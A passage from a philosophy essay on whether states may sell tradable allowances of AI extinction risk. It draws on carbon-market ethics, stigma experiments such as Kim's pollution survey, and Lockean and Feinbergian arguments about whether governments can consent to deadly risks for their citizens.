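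Most workers do have heirs, and for them extinction risk differs from the risk of a dangerous job. When a diver dies, unspent wages and any life insurance go to the family, and many people take dangerous jobs to provide for their families in this way. After an extinction, nobody would be left to inherit or spend the money. The difference in money terms is again tiny, because it affects the payment only in the one case in 80,000. The loss, however, is much larger. A parent who takes a dangerous job to pay for a child's education risks only their own life, but a parent who accepts money for extinction risk is staking the child's life too. Concern for family, the usual reason for accepting hazard pay, is therefore a reason to refuse payment for extinction risk, or at least to demand far more.

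Governments regularly accept dangers on their citizens' behalf. Afterwards they can pay pensions to widows, hold inquiries and change the rules, and voters can vote out the ministers responsible. These remedies depend on the state outlasting the people it put at risk. After an extinction, no government would be left to correct the mistake or answer for it, so everything that makes the bargain fair would have to happen beforehand. This is a serious objection to selling extinction risk, although it applies equally to a government that permits the risk without charging for it.

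Goodin's argument has its most practical use in disasters that leave survivors. When a diver dies, the economy that gives the diver's savings their value carries on. But if an AI catastrophe kills half the population and disables ports and power stations, a government's foreign bank deposits may buy very little when people need them most. A selling state could reduce this problem by spending the money early on things that would still be useful, such as food stores, backup power and vaccine factories. People can also enjoy the money before a disaster, since a payment made at the start of a decade could pay for nine good years even if disaster came in the tenth.

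### Whether a price treats lives as replaceable

Another group of critics would object even if the state owned the allowance and could use the money. They often start from Immanuel Kant, who held that anything with a price can be replaced by something else as its equivalent, while anything above all price has a dignity. Applied to emissions trading, the argument is:

1. To put a price on something is to treat it as replaceable by anything else that costs the same.
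2. Nature has a value that nothing else can replace.
3. Emissions trading puts a price on nature.
4. Therefore emissions trading treats something irreplaceable as replaceable.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel adds that pricing nature encourages people to value it only for its uses. He also argues that a market gives things to those most able to pay, who may not value them most. Goodin, quoted by Beder, has a similar worry about letting one person's environment depend on "another's unwarranted riches".

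Caney and Hepburn answer that a price for using something is not a price for the thing itself. Dirix and colleagues illustrate this with a hiker who pays an entrance fee at an ancient forest. She doesn't think the fee measures the forest's worth, and she may be glad to pay it because it helps preserve the trees. Caney separates three beliefs about markets: that they create value, that they discover it, and that they can protect things that have it. A supporter of emissions trading needs to hold only the last. Beckerman and Pasek (2003), in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, also reject the claim that pricing makes pollution markets immoral.

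The early crash in European carbon prices supports the distinction, because nobody took it to mean that the climate had lost value. In *Cashing in on climate change* (2011), Page reports that an allowance fell from €31 to €11 in the spring of 2006 and to €0.03 by the end of 2007, partly because firms could not save allowances for the next phase.

Aldred accepts that a price need not measure a thing's worth, but says that in practice it "sets up a rival account of value". Heutel and Kelleher take him to mean that a price adopted only to enforce a limit will end up influencing where the limit is set. Page is less worried, because people put money values on their homes and pets and still love them. An owner may even ask a high price for a pet so that the buyer will look after it.

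Aldred's worry has more force for AI than for carbon, because an AI risk allowance is measured in danger to human life rather than tonnes of gas, so its price is easily converted into a price per death. Suppose the state in the earlier example sells its share for $10 billion, or $100 per citizen. That is $8 million for each of the 1,250 expected deaths at home, which is roughly the figure regulators in rich countries use when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. But it is only $100,000 for each of the 100,000 expected deaths worldwide. Finance ministries would soon know both numbers, and a developer asking for a looser cap would quote whichever helped its case.

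Page's best reply to the Kantian argument also doesn't apply to AI risk trading. He says that Kant was writing about human beings, and that critics need several unexplained steps to extend his argument to forests and the atmosphere. Critics of AI risk trading don't need those steps, because the danger is to human beings.

Putting a price on a small risk of death is different from putting a price on a life. Many people who would not sell their lives for any sum will accept the small risk of driving across town to save $20. Governments make the same kind of choice when they decide how many crash barriers to build, and a government that set no limit on spending per life saved would run out of money for everything else. If a government may put a price on risk when it builds roads, selling an AI risk allowance can't be wrong merely because the allowance has a price.

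The objection is more convincing when applied to treating different risks as interchangeable. Page lists four properties of a genuine commodity: it is a mere object, one unit can replace another, people can compare its value with that of other goods, and it has a money equivalent. European carbon allowances pass the replaceability test because every tonne has much the same effect, but AI risks would not. A one-in-80,000 chance of killing everyone and a one-in-8,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity both amount to 100,000 expected deaths. A registry that counted only expected deaths would let a developer swap one for the other, even though the smaller catastrophe would leave 7.2 billion people who could rebuild and have children. A treaty could avoid this particular mistake by issuing separate allowances for extinction risk and forbidding anyone to convert one kind into the other.

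The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Heutel and Kelleher discuss, thinks that people should regard some goods as having no price, but she still accepts some trade-offs involving them. She wants society to protect some natural places completely and to bargain over others. By analogy, states might trade the risk of lesser disasters but keep extinction risk off the market, with a common authority deciding, without payment, which projects could carry any risk of extinction.

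Defending that arrangement requires a reason why taking money makes the same risk worse. The philosopher John O'Neill, whom Page quotes, offers one about the environment. He says that how people treat the natural world expresses their relation to their children, and that accepting a price would betray that relation. This applies even better to extinction than to pollution, but it depends on what the money is for. A government that sold its allowance to build a palace would fit O'Neill's description well. It is much harder to say how the sale would betray the children if the money went to children's hospitals and the project would have gone ahead elsewhere anyway.

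## Whether a market removes the moral stigma from endangering others

A company that knowingly endangers the public usually suffers moral stigma, meaning that people disapprove of what it does because they think it wrong, apart from any price or penalty. Customers leave, good engineers refuse to join, and voters ask for stricter laws. Some critics of pollution markets fear that putting a price on pollution removes this disapproval. If they are right, and the same holds for AI, a market in risk could make developers less careful than a fixed limit would.

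### Fines and fees

Michael Sandel made this case in the *New York Times* in 1997, when the United States was insisting at the Kyoto climate conference that countries should be free to trade emissions. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A community that fines someone condemns what they did. A community that charges a fee only wants to be paid.
2. Under a fixed limit on pollution, a polluter that exceeds the limit pays a fine and is known to have done wrong.
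3. Under tradable permits, the same polluter buys a permit, so the fine has become a fee.
4. Polluters and the public then come to see pollution as an ordinary business cost, and the stigma weakens.
5. Rich countries that buy their way out of cutting emissions also weaken the sense of shared sacrifice on which future cooperation depends.

Sandel compares the buyer to a rich hiker who throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and treats the fine as a reasonable price for the convenience. The hiker has done something wrong even though he paid the fine. With tradable permits, he could avoid the fine by hiring someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas.

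Sandel later conceded that emitting carbon dioxide, unlike littering, is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, and that the stigma should attach to emitting far too much. He also accepts that nobody can predict with certainty how a price will affect people's attitudes. More broadly, Sandel (2013) objects that market values and reasoning increasingly reach into parts of life that other norms used to govern.

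His concession about carbon doesn't carry over easily to AI, because a single AI project could be catastrophic. AI risk also differs from litter in the canyon, because litter always does some damage, while most risky projects would hurt nobody. Drunk driving is a closer comparison. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but people still condemn them. Selling a capped number of drunk-driving permits would appal most voters, even if the government could prove that the roads would be no more dangerous. But ordinary driving also puts strangers at risk, and it carries no stigma. Whether AI development is more like drunk driving or ordinary driving depends on how large the risk is and what the public gets in return.

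Sandel makes a prediction and a moral judgement, and either could be true without the other. He predicts that people will disapprove of pollution less once polluters can pay for it. He also argues that a rich country acts wrongly if it pays someone else to do its share of reducing pollution, even if people still disapprove of pollution as much as before.

### Paying someone else to make the sacrifice

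Suppose a river is rising and every household in a village has to fill a hundred sandbags. A rich family pays a neighbour to fill its hundred and stays indoors. The wall is just as high and the neighbour is glad of the money, but the other villagers may resent it, and some may not help with the next flood.

Caney replies that the moral judgement concerns good conduct, not what justice permits. The family may lack public spirit, but it has wronged nobody if the wall holds and the neighbour got a fair wage. Caney and Hepburn list the worry that trading lets the wealthy evade their responsibilities as one of the ethical objections to carbon markets, and they conclude that only objections about distributional justice survive.

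Caney's reply seems right for a carbon market with a tight cap, where the buyer's money pays for somebody else's restraint. It seems wrong when a state sells "hot air", an allowance that would otherwise have stayed unused, because nobody makes the sacrifice. In the village, the rich family would be paying a neighbour for bags the neighbour had already filled, and counting them twice. The wall would be a hundred bags short, which is an injustice to everyone behind it and not just bad manners. The reply still holds where another developer would have used the allowance anyway.

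Step 5 is also partly a prediction about whether countries will go on cooperating after some have bought their way out. It may or may not hold for AI. A government that had restrained its own laboratories might well abandon a treaty if it saw a rival's laboratories buying allowances from a dozen small states. But the American pollution programmes that Tietenberg studied had stricter limits because firms could trade, so a ban on trading might lead countries to agree to weaker limits on AI. I know of no experiment that settles the question for states.

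Dirix and colleagues sympathise with some of these complaints and propose an escalating tax on additional allowances, so that a rich emitter still bears a considerable sacrifice. For AI, the tax might start at 10 percent of the price for the first eightieth of the cap that a developer bought and rise by ten percentage points with each further eightieth, so that the tenth eightieth would cost twice its untaxed price. This would discourage one developer from buying a large part of the world's permitted risk, but a rich enough developer could still pay.

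### An experiment on stigma

Sandel's prediction is easier to test. Kim (2023), in *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, points out that critics often compare a pollution market with a complete ban. The fair comparison is between pollution that a firm has paid for and pollution that a fixed limit allows for free, since any limit short of a ban permits some pollution.

Kim made that comparison with a nationally representative panel of Americans, who gave 2,474 responses in September and October 2023. She preregistered her main predictions. Participants read about malzene, an invented air pollutant that causes asthma and chest pain and harms plants. Kim chose fairly mild harms so that people would not all condemn it as strongly as they could. She randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no regulation, a fixed limit for each company (a "mandate"), a tax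 per ton, or a cap-and-trade market. Each regulation had estimated health benefits of $40 million a year and costs of $30 million. The descriptions of the tax and the market stressed prices and trading, to give Sandel's prediction the best chance of being confirmed.

Participants then rated how morally bad and shameful it was to emit malzene. Those in the three regulated conditions also judged two imaginary companies. Alpha Corp. emitted 10 tons and obeyed the rules, while Beta Corp. emitted 13 tons, three more than its limit, tax payments or permits allowed.

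| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Mandate | Tax | Cap-and-trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral stigma of emitting malzene | 62.9 | 67.2 | 64.0 |
| How harmful malzene is | 80.1 | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| How bad Alpha is (obeys the rules) | 43.6 | 57.1 | 58.2 |
| How bad Beta is (breaks the rules) | 69.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

Stigma did not fall under either market policy. The 95 percent confidence intervals rule out any fall under the tax and a fall of more than about 2 points under cap-and-trade. The small rise under the tax disappears when Kim weights the sample to match the population, so it probably means little.

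The judgements of Alpha contradict Sandel's prediction. Under the mandate, 44 percent of participants judged the obedient company morally bad, compared with 58 percent under the tax and 65 percent under cap-and-trade. Kim did not preregister this way of dividing the answers, but she did predict the difference in average ratings. Her explanation is that a company below a fixed limit has the state's permission, whereas one that must pay for every ton never gets such clear approval.

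Kim also found some sign of the effect that worries Sandel. People who read about the tax were slightly more likely to think the government did not regard malzene as morally bad, and people who thought so tended to condemn it less. But those who read about the tax also considered it much less effective than the mandate and were somewhat more likely to want the government to do more, and people who wanted more done tended to condemn malzene more. The two tendencies may roughly cancel out. This part of the analysis is exploratory, and cause and effect could run the other way, since people who already think malzene is terrible will want more done about it.

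Overall, 82 percent of participants thought markets in pollution were wrong. Kim suggests that people may use the stigma argument to justify a dislike they already have. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, attribute part of that dislike to concern about cost. In their survey of 1,817 Americans, people preferred fixed standards to taxes and cap-and-trade even when every policy cut pollution by the same amount, mainly because they expected standards to add less to their electricity bills. The 292 environmental economists in a separate survey did not share that belief.

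Jiang and colleagues also found that people wanted weaker targets under market policies than under standards. If voters felt the same way about AI, allowing trade might lead to a looser cap even though nobody had become more tolerant of danger. But electricity bills are a familiar household cost and a cap on AI risk has no obvious equivalent, so the result may not transfer.

Participants in Kim's study read one description once, while a real market would run for decades and might slowly come to seem normal. Kim doubts that familiarity would support Sandel's view, because people who had got used to a market would also stop seeing it as a sign that the government didn't care. Opinions about pollution may also be too settled for a new regulation to shift, in which case opinions about a newer harm, such as AI risk, might shift more easily. The most important limitation is that Kim asked members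 of the public to judge companies, and did not test how the companies themselves respond.

The study appeared in the *Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis* in 2025, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Hajin Kim*. The figures above come from the December 2023 draft. A later draft, Kim (2024), gives the largest possible fall under cap-and-trade as 4 percent. This is close to the earlier result, since 2.4 points is just under 4 percent of 62.9. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

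### Late parents and Swiss villagers

Two older studies are the usual evidence that money drives out moral motives. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. When some of the centres introduced a fine, lateness went up. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed that parents had felt guilty about imposing on the teacher, and that the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying.

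Later researchers have had mixed success in reproducing this result. Kim reports that Metcalf and colleagues (2020) got contrary results, but they asked people online to imagine how late they would be, which is weak evidence of how parents actually behave. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2020) gave people a real task in a laboratory and found some support for the original result, since fines reduced effort among the participants who cared most about others' interests.

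In the other study, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, first without compensation and then with an offer of money. Support fell when money was offered, although on a simple economic view better terms for the same site should have raised it. They concluded that many residents had thought of accepting the site as a civic duty, and that payment undermined this motive. A sceptic could answer that people sometimes take a generous offer as a sign that the danger is greater than they had thought. People might also answer an interviewer differently from how they would vote on a real contract.

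These results don't contradict Kim's, because the parents were deciding whether to inconvenience someone else, the villagers were deciding whether to accept a danger themselves, and Kim's participants were judging a stranger. One person could easily stay late at work and pay the day-care fine, turn down money to live near nuclear waste, and condemn a company that pays to pollute.

The studies also have different baselines. The day-care centres went from no penalty to a penalty, and the Swiss interviewers from no payment to a payment, whereas Kim compared one regulation with another. So money may well weaken a motive that had been working without any regulation, while a tax weakens it no more than a fixed limit would.

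Some evidence compares how people respond to a price and to a penalty when making their own choices. In 1996, San Diego began letting solo drivers pay to use lanes reserved for car pools. According to Kim, citing Strahilevitz (2000), about 15 percent of drivers in those lanes were breaking the rule before the change, and about 3 percent drove alone without paying afterwards. Car-pooling also rose. But the fee was $2 and the fine was over $200, so paying made sense whatever drivers felt about the rule, and enforcement may have become stricter. In a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels, Werner and Edenhofer (2020), calling the same charge a price or a fine made no significant difference to how much participants chose to emit.

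An experiment by Feldman and Perez (2009) seems to support Sandel, since Israeli participants were less outraged by pollution under a tax than under traditional rules. But this could be because the polluter in the tax condition had paid what it owed, while the polluters in the other conditions had broken the law.

### What stigma does to AI developers

No study has tested any of this on AI developers or on governments trading risk. Whether a market would weaken their restraint depends first on how much of that restraint comes from stigma today. An executive who thinks a rival would build the same system anyway, and less carefully, may feel little shame about a one-in-80,000 chance of disaster, so a price would have little shame to remove. An engineer who stays out of frontier AI for reasons of conscience is more like the parents who had been coming on time, and might take the job once the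 company could show that it had paid for every unit of risk. Safety teams most need conscientious people, and in Kornhauser's experiment those were the participants who responded badly to fines.

Outside pressure may hold up better. A developer depends on customers, employees, investors and voters, all of whom are observers like Kim's participants. Shoppers can't tell which of thousands of factories bought carbon allowances last year, but they could easily read a public registry of the few frontier AI developers and the amount of danger each one creates. A developer might pay a good deal to avoid being listed as the most dangerous. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) analyses how material incentives interact with honour and stigma, and how a law also expresses a society's values. Its approach suggests treating such publicity as part of the incentive, alongside the price.

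How a treaty distributes allowances may matter more than whether it allows trade. In Kim's cap-and-trade condition, companies had to buy a permit for every ton. She expects the extra stigma on companies that comply to disappear if they can pollute up to some limit for free. If a government likewise gave its developers free allowances, they could present their share of the danger as officially approved, and disapproval would fall mainly on those that bought more. To keep all developers under moral pressure, governments would have to charge for every allowance, including those they issue to their own developers.

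Kim's figures suggest a different problem with markets. Participants rated the company that broke the rules 26 points worse than the one that obeyed them under the mandate, but only about 18 points worse under the tax and cap-and-trade. A company that cares about its reputation therefore gains less by obeying the law in a market, because the public partly condemns it even when it does. A company that cheated on malzene might emit a few extra tons. An AI developer that decided it might as well cheat could hide a risk many times larger than its allowances covered, and inspectors might find out only after a disaster. Kim did not predict this result, so it needs to be replicated, but it seems a better reason to worry about an AI risk market than the loss of stigma that Sandel feared.

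Governments are harder to compare with the people in these studies. A parent who arrives late has to face the teacher, whereas a finance ministry selling an allowance deals with a registry, and the officials responsible may have moved to other jobs before anything goes wrong. On the other hand, governments deal with the same few counterparts for decades and care about being thought reliable, which makes them more like the villagers with the sandbags than the respondents to an anonymous survey. A minister might also hesitate to sign a contract that the opposition could describe as selling the country's children.

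The Swiss result is the one most often used to predict how citizens would react to such a contract, but it may be misleading. Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so a villager can see hosting it as a service to the country. Few people regard living with another country's AI risk as a civic duty, so an offer of money would have little sense of duty to undermine. Payment might still make citizens angrier, but at their government for selling their exposure to the risk.

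### Who would get the blame

Kim's participants had only a polluter to blame. In a sale of AI risk allowances, blame might shift to the government, which would have taken money for letting others endanger its people. One of the three statements behind Kim's 82 percent figure was that the government should not sell the right to pollute, so many people would probably condemn the selling state at least as readily as the buyer.

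People can hold both parties to a sale fully responsible, as they do with someone who bribes an official and the official who takes the bribe. But a developer that bought the right to endanger people would have an excuse that an ordinary polluter lacks, because those people had agreed to the danger through their government and received a fair price. This excuse could do more to protect the developer's reputation than any change in how people feel about markets in general.

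Shifting blame towards the seller would also make the project less safe. After the sale, the developer can slow the training run, pay for more testing or shut the system down, but the selling state can't. Public disapproval therefore does the most good when the developer feels it. A treaty could help by keeping the buyer liable for any harm and requiring it to publish what it has bought and what it is doing to reduce the danger.

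In any case, the buyer in the earlier example could claim consent from at most one in 80 of the people the project endangers. Even that claim fails if a government has no authority to accept such a danger on behalf of citizens who never agreed to it.

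## Whether citizens' consent can be delegated to a government

Consent is delegated when one party authorises another to give it on their behalf. A patient who expects to lose consciousness can name her sister to make medical decisions for her, and doctors may then act on the sister's decisions. A government that sold an AI risk allowance would need similar authority before it, or the buyer, could claim that its citizens had agreed to the danger. It isn't obvious that citizens have ever given a government this authority, or even that they have it themselves.

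### The conditions of valid consent

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for valid consent in most detail, partly in reaction to Nazi experiments on prisoners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), a person consents to a particular act "under a certain description", so a man who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might do. He must also understand what he is agreeing to, choose freely and be mentally capable of deciding, and he may change his mind even after agreeing several times.

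In the earlier example, a state sells a one-in-80,000 risk of extinction for $100 per citizen. A citizen could read that figure on a ballot paper, but it would not rest on a count of past deaths, as an anaesthetist's figures do, so the true risk might easily be ten times higher. This uncertainty need not invalidate her consent. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a patient who ignores a clear explanation is responsible for her own ignorance. A government could offer that opportunity by publishing the estimate, the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it, unless the developer insisted on keeping the project secret.

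Even if her choice is free in the sense that nobody threatens her, a citizen can't escape the danger by opposing the sale the way a patient can avoid an operation's risks by refusing it. She still faces the danger from the other 79 shares, and from this one too if someone would have used it anyway. In that case she can decide only whether to take the $100, so her agreement would be weak evidence that she accepts the danger.

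An ordinary election would not make a citizen's consent specific to the sale, since she may have voted for the governing party because of its policies on schools and taxes. A referendum on the sale would be much better, especially if the contract named the project and barred the buyer from reselling the allowance or switching to a different design.

Revocability is the hardest condition to meet. A patient can stop an operation on her own by changing her mind before the anaesthetic takes effect, but a citizen who changes her mind about the sale has to win over other voters, wait for an election and hope the next government can buy the allowance back. A treaty could give every seller the right to buy its allowance back until the buyer's project began. Even then, nobody could withdraw from an extinction risk individually, because ending the project for one person would mean ending it for everyone.

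A refusal has to meet a far lower standard than consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a patient's refusal usually counts even when she lacks the information she would need to give valid consent. This rule works for surgery on one person, but if it applied to shared risks, one badly informed citizen could block the sale, along with most roads and power stations.

### Substitutes for asking everyone

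Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a rule of actual consent would lead to "a society of stalemates", in which everyone would block everyone else. For example, you could forbid your neighbours to drive in your town because they might run you over, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might make them ill.

In *Risk and Consent*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (1982) argues that a central authority must justify decisions that put people at risk. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will settle how safe is safe enough, and considers the consent of the people affected the most promising basis for justifying them. But no authority can obtain actual consent from a large population, so he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models of consent in order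 of strength, each of which can justify more decisions than the one before it but is also more controversial.

A selling government would face the same trade-off. It might claim that voters had authorised the sale, which is fairly uncontroversial but covers only sales that voters knew about. It might claim that people had tacitly consented by their behaviour, which covers more people on weaker evidence. Or it might claim that any reasonable person would have agreed, which covers everybody and could excuse almost anything if the government also decided who was reasonable. (This ranking is an illustration and not MacLean's own list.)

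In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, MacLean (1986) points out that legislatures set up most safety agencies but did not give them unlimited authority. An agency still has to show how a particular decision rests on the consent of the governed. A finance ministry with a general power to sell state assets would have the same problem if it sold an AI risk allowance under that power.

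The claim about reasonable people is a claim about hypothetical consent. Doctors rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends its moral importance in some cases by separating two things people value about running their own lives. These are sovereignty, or having the final say, and non-alienation, or living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. A surgeon who can't ask the patient can at least respect the patient's commitments. Citizens can be asked, however, so a government that could have held a referendum but didn't has denied them the final say, even if it guessed their answer correctly.

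The government might also guess wrongly about what its citizens would accept. Hansson notes that philosophers have never found one rule for choosing under risk that all reasonable people would accept. One person might multiply the harm by its probability and decide that $100 is a fair price, while another might refuse any avoidable chance of extinction, however small. If the government predicts that everyone would agree because it assumes everyone reasons like the first person, it is relying on that assumption rather than on its citizens' consent.

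An essay published by IGCC (2026), a University of California institute that studies global conflict and cooperation, gives more support to acting without consent. It argues that universal informed consent is unattainable in the energy market, and that people instead trust institutions to act professionally. It also objects that critics hold nuclear power accountable for harm it might do, but don't hold other fuels accountable for harm they already do. These are good reasons to let competent regulators decide which reactors are safe enough to run, but people can trust regulators' judgement without authorising anyone to take money for the risk.

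### Using AI products as tacit consent

Many of the people whom a catastrophe would kill already use AI, and a developer might argue that they have accepted the danger by using it. They know, or could easily find out, that many experts consider the technology risky, and they use it anyway because it is useful. On this view, people who freely take the benefits of an activity also accept its risks.

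Arguments from tacit consent go back to the English philosopher John Locke. In *Second Treatise of Government* (Locke, 1689), he holds that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways has tacitly consented to obey its laws. In *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (MacLean, 2006), MacLean applies the idea to driving, which endangers pedestrians who never explicitly agreed to the risk. He admits he doesn't know how the consent process works, but thinks "some sort of tacit consent" must justify the use of cars.

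Locke's traveller can leave, though, and his obligation ends when he does. An AI user who cancels her subscription is in as much danger as before, and a farmer who has never used a computer is in the same danger. David Hume made a similar objection to Locke in the eighteenth century. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The case for consent is weaker still with AI, because the people endangered can't escape the risk at all.

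The argument also assumes that users have agreed to more than they have. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using an existing system, while the main danger may come from a more powerful one that the company has yet to train. Her subscription may help pay for that training, but this doesn't mean she consents to the risks, just as a motorist who buys petrol helps pay for new oil wells without agreeing to have one drilled under her house.

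Tacit consent is more plausible for the ordinary risks of using the product. If a company clearly warns that its chatbot makes mistakes, an adult who relies on it for a recipe has accepted the chance that the recipe is wrong. A heavy user might also look inconsistent if she demanded an immediate end to all AI development. Neither point gives a government any authority, because whatever the user accepted, she accepted in a transaction with the company that did not involve her government.

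### Locke's argument against delegation

Locke's book also contains the classic argument that citizens cannot hand a government unlimited power over their lives. He makes part of it in a chapter on slavery and the rest in one on the limits of the legislature. With two further steps to apply it to AI, the argument is:

1. Nobody can transfer to another person more power than they have themselves.
2. Nobody has absolute, arbitrary power over their own life.
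3. A government has only the power that its members transferred to it.
4. Therefore no government has absolute, arbitrary power over its citizens' lives.
5. A government that sells permission to put its citizens' lives at risk is using such a power.
6. Therefore no government may make the sale.

Steps 1 to 4 are Locke's own. Step 5 is the weakest, because he does not object to every deadly use of authority. By arbitrary power he means power that a ruler may use at will, without fixed laws or a public purpose. In his example, a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may hang him for refusing, but neither may take a penny of the soldier's money. The power to give deadly orders exists to preserve the army and, through it, the country, and taking the soldier's money does not serve that purpose.

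By the same reasoning, a government could accept a deadly risk from AI if doing so protected its people. Suppose the leading powers would agree to a strict cap only if they could buy allowances, and without a cap everyone would be in far more danger. A state that sold its share to secure that agreement would be like the general who orders a charge to save the army, while one that sold only to balance its budget would be more like a general who rented the battalion to a neighbouring king.

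Even the second general has a possible defence, because the rent might save lives too. The state in the example would receive $10 billion for 1,250 expected deaths at home. If it spent the money on safer roads and hospitals at $4 million for each life saved, it would save 2,500 people. But Locke would make it count foreigners as well, since he thinks no human law is valid if it conflicts with "the preservation of mankind". The sale creates 100,000 expected deaths worldwide, so the money would have to save a life for every $100,000. Some health programmes in poor countries save lives for much less, so a government could conceivably pass the test, though probably few finance ministers would want to spend all the proceeds abroad.

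Locke argues that a legislature gets its lawmaking power from the people and cannot transfer it to anyone else. If this limit also applies to decisions about danger, the state could sell permission for a fixed amount of risk from a project it had examined, but it could not let the buyer decide how much danger was acceptable.

### Waiving the right to life and giving it up

The second premise conflicts with the common belief that people's lives are their own. Locke's reason for the premise was religious: he thought that people belong to the God who made them. Even so, he remarks that a slave who finds life unbearable can bring on his own death by resisting his master. It is debatable whether Locke approved of this or was only observing it.

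Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, interprets the right to life without assuming that God owns our lives. Jefferson called that right "unalienable", which seems to rule out helping a dying patient end her life even when she asks. Feinberg answers that she can waive the right without alienating it. Waiving a right means releasing other people from a duty on some occasion, as a landowner does when she invites a stranger onto her land. If the landowner alienated her right, she would give it up entirely and could no longer decide who comes in.

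Life is harder to lend out than land, because a dead person can't take it back. Feinberg therefore uses stranger examples. In one, the men of a village hold an annual contest in which volunteers hunt each other in a forest for an hour, and none can recover his right not to be killed until the hour is over. In another, a person signs a contract that lets someone else kill them at any time, in return for a large payment to third parties. The contract is permanent, so the signer has lost the right altogether. Feinberg places ordinary waivers at the other end of the scale, such as a living will refusing treatment, which the patient can revoke at any time.

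An AI risk allowance is closest to the forest contest because it lasts for a fixed period, perhaps a decade, after which the surviving citizens regain their full protection. Unlike the contract to be killed, it does not permit the buyer to kill anyone on purpose. A right to repurchase the allowance would make it more like the living will until the project began. So if citizens may waive their protection against small risks, one allowance would not take away their right to life.

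People may plainly consent to some risks to their lives. Feinberg mentions mountain climbing and motor racing, which people do for fun. Locke's premises are that no one can transfer a power she lacks, and that no one has the power to destroy her own life at will. A climber doesn't claim that power, so the second premise allows her to climb. She does have the power to accept danger for her own reasons, and the first premise doesn't stop her from transferring it to someone else.

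Feinberg still thinks the state may ban the forest contest, because it would leave many widows and orphans and because social pressure would make it doubtful that the participants were volunteers. He also says people's authority over their own lives ends where other people's rights begin. A climber may risk her own life but may not start an avalanche above a village. Citizens who authorised a sale could likewise accept only the danger to themselves, and 79 of every 80 people in danger would live elsewhere. Locke's first premise therefore restricts the sale more than his second, because even people with full power over their own lives have no power over other people's lives to transfer.

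A defender could reply that the neighbours' governments accepted the danger when they signed the treaty. If governments can consent for their people at all, they did so then, and the later sale only changes who uses the allowance. This is a fair reply for countries that joined, but countries outside the treaty never accepted the danger. Even in the countries that joined, a population that agreed to a maximum risk, expecting much of it to go unused, has not clearly agreed to trades that use all of it.

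Even if a citizen may waive her protection for a particular project, giving the government general authority to waive it whenever it thinks best would hand over the discretion that Feinberg says she can't alienate. A power of attorney avoids this problem because the person who signs it can cancel it, whereas a citizen can't cancel her government's authority by herself. She can vote or emigrate, but emigrating doesn't reduce her exposure to extinction.

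Feinberg describes an extreme view on which a free adult may give up any right, as long as the choice is fully voluntary, but he notes that the state might never have good enough evidence that it was voluntary. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* attributes to Feinberg's later work a similar idea of personal sovereignty, which includes the power to waive or transfer almost all such rights. On this view citizens could authorise their government to sell their exposure to the risk, but somebody would still have to show that they had done so. No constitution mentions the sale of extinction risk, and few voters have thought about it.

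### Deadly risks that governments already accept

The best argument that governments have this authority is that they already use it routinely. When a government builds a road, it knows that some of the people who use it will die there. It licenses power stations whose smoke shortens lives, or whose reactors might melt down. It conscripts young men and sends them into combat. Governments with nuclear weapons accept some chance of a war that would kill a large part of their population, usually without asking voters. If these decisions are legitimate without everyone's consent, it is hard to see why a one-in-80,000 risk from AI should be an exception.

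Nuclear deterrence is the closest comparison. Its danger is catastrophic, nobody can opt out and much of the harm would fall on foreigners. The comparison will not persuade pacifists, because it works only for people who think deterrence is legitimate. Those people usually justify the weapons by saying that they prevent attack or conquest. Deterrence is therefore a good precedent for a sale that secures a strict cap, but a poor one for a sale that funds something unrelated to safety, such as a stadium.

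Hansson offers a principle that could cover the less controversial cases. He presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what overrides it. Allowing any risk with a greater total benefit is too permissive, because a factory could poison its neighbours as long as enough people elsewhere profited. But if each separate risk had to benefit everyone it endangered, strangers couldn't drive, so Hansson considers that too strict. He therefore lets people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving if I may endanger you in the same way. More broadly, I may be exposed to risk from a nearby factory whose products only you use if you live near one whose products I use.

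Such a system might still give one class a comfortable life and another all the dangerous jobs, leaving the second class barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final rule excludes this by permitting a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person at risk. A government would have to justify the danger to each person and also show that the total benefits exceed the total harm.

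The rule doesn't require consent, so it could support a sale even if citizens' consent can't be delegated. The state in the example could make a reasonable case to its citizens. Each receives $100, which matches the danger at the usual regulatory rate of $8 million per expected death. Economists call that rate the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone would have used the share anyway, the added risk costs each citizen only $10, and the sale leaves them $90 ahead. Extinction risk is also unusually equal. Rich people can move away from a chemical plant, but they and government ministers have the same chance as other citizens of dying in an extinction.

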